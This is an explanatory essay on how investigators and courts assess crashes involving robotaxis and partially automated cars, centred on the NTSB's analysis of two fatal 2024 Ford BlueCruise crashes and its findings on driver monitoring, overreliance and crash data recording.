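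Some people exploit the cars' caution. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Others have stood in front of occupied cars, leaving the passengers unable to drive away. A passenger might therefore trust a robotaxi to avoid a crash but not to get them away from a threatening stranger.

These cases show that people can exploit the cars, but not how often they do. The companies are in the best position to find out, because their cars record nearby pedestrians. They could publish how often people step out in front of a moving robotaxi at close range, and whether this becomes more common the longer robotaxis operate in a city.

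## Crash investigations where a person was meant to be watching

Unlike a robotaxi, a partially automated (Level 2) car has a driver, so crash investigators have to find out what that person was doing as well as what the software did. They can sometimes do this to within a fraction of a second, because the car may have recorded its speed, the pedals, the steering and where the driver was looking. They cannot learn from a crash how often other drivers behave the same way without crashing.

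Investigators can count crashes but not the miles people drove while inattentive, so they cannot calculate the risk per inattentive mile. Dnistran reports a billion hands-free miles for Ford's BlueCruise. If drivers paid dangerously little attention on one mile in every 1,000, they drove a million miles that way. If the share was one in 100, they drove ten million, and the same number of crashes would mean a tenth of the risk per inattentive mile.

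### Two crashes in eight days

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise steering in hands-free mode hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 miles per hour, and the Honda's driver died. Eight days later, another Mach-E in the same mode hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia at 72.4 miles per hour. The Elantra's driver had pulled up behind a broken-down Toyota Prius to help. He and the driver of the Prius died. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs both crashes. In each, neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked or steered away.

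In San Antonio the road was straight and lit. The Honda was in clear view from 1,300 feet, about 12 seconds away at the Ford's speed, and some of its rear lights were probably on. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds.

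The car had also warned him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. It gives this warning after a driver has looked away for at least five seconds, and possibly eight, so the NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The period is actually a few seconds longer than 30, because he was already looking away before the first warning. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention.

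In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford was travelling at more than 70 mph at 3:16 a.m. in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB estimates that the driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, about twice the legal standard of 0.08, based on a hospital test taken three and a half hours later. Cannabis may have impaired her further. A camera image from two seconds before impact shows her facing forward and holding what looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel.

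She had less time to react than the San Antonio driver. The curve of the road limited the view of the Elantra to about 524 feet, or five seconds at 71 miles per hour, and a car ahead of her blocked part of that view until it swerved. At 45 miles per hour she would have had nearly eight seconds.

In San Antonio, by contrast, alcohol may explain why the Honda had stopped in a traffic lane. Its driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal limit, but the NTSB could not establish why he stopped. Police found no signs that the Ford's driver was intoxicated. The NTSB never obtained the records for his second phone, so it cannot fully rule out phone use earlier in the drive. The gaze data suggest that he was looking at the screen in the final seconds.

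### Why the cars did not brake

BlueCruise's cruise control was not designed to brake in either situation. Above 65 miles per hour, it does not slow for stationary vehicles, meaning those the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this limit because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and needless braking at high speed endangers the traffic behind. The Tesla owners who complained of sudden stops on empty highways experienced the opposite error. With the same sensors, a manufacturer can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

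An owner would have difficulty discovering this limit. The car can respond to traffic that slows to a halt because it has already registered those vehicles as moving. A driver could therefore commute for months and come to believe that the car stops for stopped traffic, without ever encountering a vehicle that was stationary when first detected. The manual warns that the cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system, but does not say that it ignores stationary vehicles above 65.

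Both cars also had automatic emergency braking switched on. It brakes only when the radar and camera together provide high confidence. In Philadelphia the combined system registered the stopped Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, from about 49 feet away. Its confidence was 0 on a scale where braking requires 5, and the camera alone had detected no threat. The software requested a collision warning in the last fifth of a second, too late for anyone to react. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to identify a stationary car at night and at such speeds.

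From September 2029, a federal standard will require emergency braking in most new cars to prevent collisions with stopped vehicles at up to 62 miles per hour, in darkness as well as daylight, and at least to activate at up to about 90. The NTSB calculates that if the San Antonio car had begun braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 miles per hour, it would have hit the Honda at about 39. According to a study the agency cites, the chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 miles per hour and under 1% at 39.

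### What the camera counted as attention

Both cars had a camera that tracked the driver's gaze, but the software classified both drivers as attentive in the five seconds before each crash, with medium to high confidence in San Antonio and high confidence in Philadelphia.

In San Antonio the cause was a timer that triggered a warning only after the driver had looked away continuously for five seconds. Any glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds restarted the count, so a driver could spend almost the whole trip looking at the screen without a warning. This driver's last three looks at the screen were each shorter than two seconds, the limit that NHTSA recommends to designers of in-car devices, but they were dangerous because he saw so little of the road between them.

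In the Philadelphia crash, the system recorded the driver's eyes as on the road throughout. Investigators put another person in the same position in the same model of car and asked him to look at a phone resting on top of the steering wheel. Whether he held the phone upright or sideways, the software recorded him as looking through the windscreen. The camera sits on the steering column facing the driver, so it could measure the direction of his gaze but could not detect the phone blocking his view.

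Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, asks more of cars that seek its top ratings:

| Driver's behaviour | The Fords in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | No limit on the total | Detection at 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
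| Phone held against the wheel | Could count as watching the road | Detection in specified positions |

The European requirement might not have saved the driver of the Honda. The count would have restarted if the Ford's driver looked at the road for two seconds after each warning, and the investigation could not determine his pattern of glances before the last five seconds. He had also looked back at the screen soon after two warnings, so a third might have had as little effect. The stricter rule would still have made it harder for him to keep glancing at the screen for long without a warning.

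### From conduct to overreliance

The NTSB gives the probable cause of the San Antonio crash as the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation screen. It attributes the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise and disengagement from driving. The car's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane are listed as contributing factors. For the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB gives the probable cause as the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by her phone. It attributes the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. It lists her speed and Ford's failure to combine its speed-limiting function properly with BlueCruise as contributing factors.

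The NTSB defines overreliance as using automation without properly monitoring it, or in situations for which it was not designed. This definition describes conduct, is close to what Parasuraman and Riley call misuse, and clearly fits both drivers. But saying that their distraction stemmed from overreliance also implies that they would have paid more attention without the system.

This claim is fairly convincing for the San Antonio crash. A person steering by hand at 75 miles per hour could hardly look away for five seconds, do it again 20 seconds later and then spend four of the next five seconds looking at a screen without drifting out of the lane. BlueCruise evidently made the driver's inattention possible. He had bought the car new and driven it almost 12,000 miles, and the NTSB concluded that he understood the system and its limitations. His glances do not show whether he trusted the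 car to stop for the Honda or simply did not think about stopped cars.

The evidence from Philadelphia is weaker. The NTSB cites a warning 26 seconds before the crash and the position of the driver's phone, which it thinks she probably chose to avoid more warnings. But people also hold phones at the top of the wheel when they are steering themselves. The car's records show that she was driving at about 77 miles per hour before she switched BlueCruise on, so the automation did not start the speeding. Hands-free mode had been active for only 86 seconds when she crashed, and the NTSB could not establish how well she knew the system. A drunk driver using a phone at that speed might well have hit the Elantra without the automation.

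Investigators examine only the trips that ended in a crash, so hindsight makes the inference harder to assess. Ford may have the data for a better test, because one of its programmes collects data on gaze warnings from a random selection of cars. The company could count how often drivers receive two warnings within half a minute and then finish the trip safely. It could also give analysts records of both crash trips and uneventful ones, cut off before the end, and ask which drivers were overrelying on the system. If the analysts could not tell the trips apart, the crash drivers' conduct might still be dangerous, but it would be common, and warnings aimed at a few reckless drivers would not reach most of the people who drive this way.

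### The recommendations and Ford's reply

The NTSB asked Ford to make its monitoring add up short glances away from the road, tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and warn drivers soon enough to limit the time their eyes are off the road. It also asked the company to stop drivers from turning off emergency braking while BlueCruise is on, and to restrict speeding. Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control could adjust the car's speed to the posted limit, but BlueCruise worked without this function, and drivers could set the function to allow up to 20 miles per hour over the limit. Even with it on, the Philadelphia car could have entered the 45-mile-per-hour zone at 65.

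The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require better driver monitoring and crash recording in all new Level 2 cars. It also repeated an earlier call for equipment that detects alcohol impairment and prevents or limits driving. In letters sent that April, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford, NHTSA and the Department of Transportation to reply within 90 days.

Skores (2026), *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, reports that Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations and noted that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. That finding is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because the system is working as designed when its cruise control does not respond to a stopped car while travelling at 75 miles per hour, or when its timer restarts after a fifth of a second.

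Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that Ford also defended the system to NHTSA, which is investigating it. The company attributed most incidents to inattention or misuse and said that BlueCruise is safer than unassisted driving "if drivers pay attention". Before launching BlueCruise, however, Ford had tested how people used General Motors' Super Cruise, and 80% of participants missed critical cues when the system disengaged. Ford says it redesigned its displays and wording after studies like this one. The redesign may well have reduced confusion, but it would not have helped a driver who understood the system and was looking at a map.

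### Earlier investigations in Williston and Tempe

The NTSB had reached similar conclusions before. In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot struck a lorry that was crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. During the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, its sensor detected a turning force on the steering wheel for only 25 seconds. Such sensors miss a light grip, so his hands may have been on the wheel for longer. The NTSB found that he had relied too much on the automation, and that Tesla's design had let him use it on a road with crossing traffic, where Tesla had not intended it to be used.

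In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator, whose job was to supervise the car, had been looking at a phone. In its 2019 report, the NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's weak supervision of its operators. A camera had filmed the operator, but Uber's managers rarely reviewed such recordings.

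| Crash | Check on the person's attention | How the situation exceeded the system's abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Turning force on the steering wheel | Crossing traffic, on a type of road Tesla had not intended |
| Tempe, 2018 | Video that managers rarely reviewed | Pedestrian away from a marked crossing |
| San Antonio, 2024 | Gaze camera, with a count that restarted after 0.2 seconds | Stationary car at high speed, on an approved road |
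| Philadelphia, 2024 | Gaze camera, which missed the apparent phone | Stationary car at high speed, in a work zone on an approved road |

By 2024, monitoring had improved. Ford's system tracked the driver's gaze instead of relying on the steering wheel, and it warned the driver during the trip. Ford also limited hands-free driving to mapped highways, as the NTSB had urged other manufacturers to do after the Williston crash. But both Fords crashed on approved highways. Limiting where the system works can keep it off unsuitable roads, but a stopped car can appear on any road. Drivers may also reasonably take permission to let go of the wheel as a sign that the car can handle what is ahead. The Tempe crash also suggests that training and pay are not enough to keep a person watching.

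### Why the recordings matter

In 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver blamed the software. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot.

Without that record, people would have had to choose between the driver's word and the company's, and each had a reason to blame the other. Anyone who believed the driver would have concluded that a Tesla on Autopilot can accelerate into a house by itself, and might have stopped using Autopilot because of something it had not done. The record does not show why the driver pressed the pedal. Someone who mistakes the accelerator for the brake may honestly believe that the car sped up on its own. Other drivers' accounts have also conflicted with the data, including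 that of the Philadelphia driver, who told police that she had been going no faster than 64 miles per hour.

American law does not require manufacturers to record what a Level 2 system was doing before a crash. In San Antonio, the module that stores BlueCruise's data recorded nothing. Ford suggested that a loss of electrical power was the cause, but the car's hazard lights were flashing after the crash. In Philadelphia, the module kept only two seconds of data from before the impact. The NTSB says that without Ford's help, neither it nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on in either car. The European Union requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems before a crash.

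Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use, but only once they know about them. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and Ford reported 35. Tesla learned of 83% of its incidents from data that its cars sent back, whereas Ford's data programmes were not built to detect such crashes. Buyers therefore cannot tell from these figures whose system is safer, and comparing them would penalise Tesla partly for detecting more of its crashes.

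### Driver, maker and regulator

Courts may divide the blame for a crash differently from the investigators who determine its probable cause. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, although it had designed the operator's job and chosen how closely to supervise it. The operator, who had failed at that job, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

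In Benavides v. Tesla, a civil jury in Miami decided in August 2025 that a driver was 67% responsible and Tesla 33% for a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019. The driver was using Autopilot and bent down for a phone he had dropped. His car went through a junction and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked vehicle. Tesla argued that the driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Tesla's share of the compensation was about \$43 million, and the jury added \$200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict and said it would appeal.

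A manufacturer can still be at fault when the driver was pressing the accelerator. The pedal data help establish what moved the car, but the jury also had to consider whether Tesla had encouraged drivers to rely too much on Autopilot and let them use it on unsuitable roads. The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of hiding or losing data from the car, which their own expert recovered. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake.

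NHTSA, which can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, has investigated several of the same questions at Tesla. In April 2024 it began examining whether a recall of about two million cars had done enough to keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot. That October it opened an investigation into crashes with Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another, covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that the system had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes. In such cases the driver can be at fault for not intervening while the manufacturer is at fault for what the car did, so investigators should keep examining the software even if they prove the driver was inattentive.

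The regulator's share of responsibility is easier to overlook because no jury assigns it a percentage. The NTSB first recommended standard data recording for these systems in 2017, after the Williston crash. NHTSA planned a first step towards requiring it in 2024 and dropped the plan in 2025. Congress had also told the Department of Transportation to require technology against drunk driving in new cars by November 2024, and the department missed the deadline. The Philadelphia crash happened before that deadline, so meeting it would not have stopped that driver, but the requirement could reduce the number of later cars that let a drunk person switch on a system that needs a sober driver.
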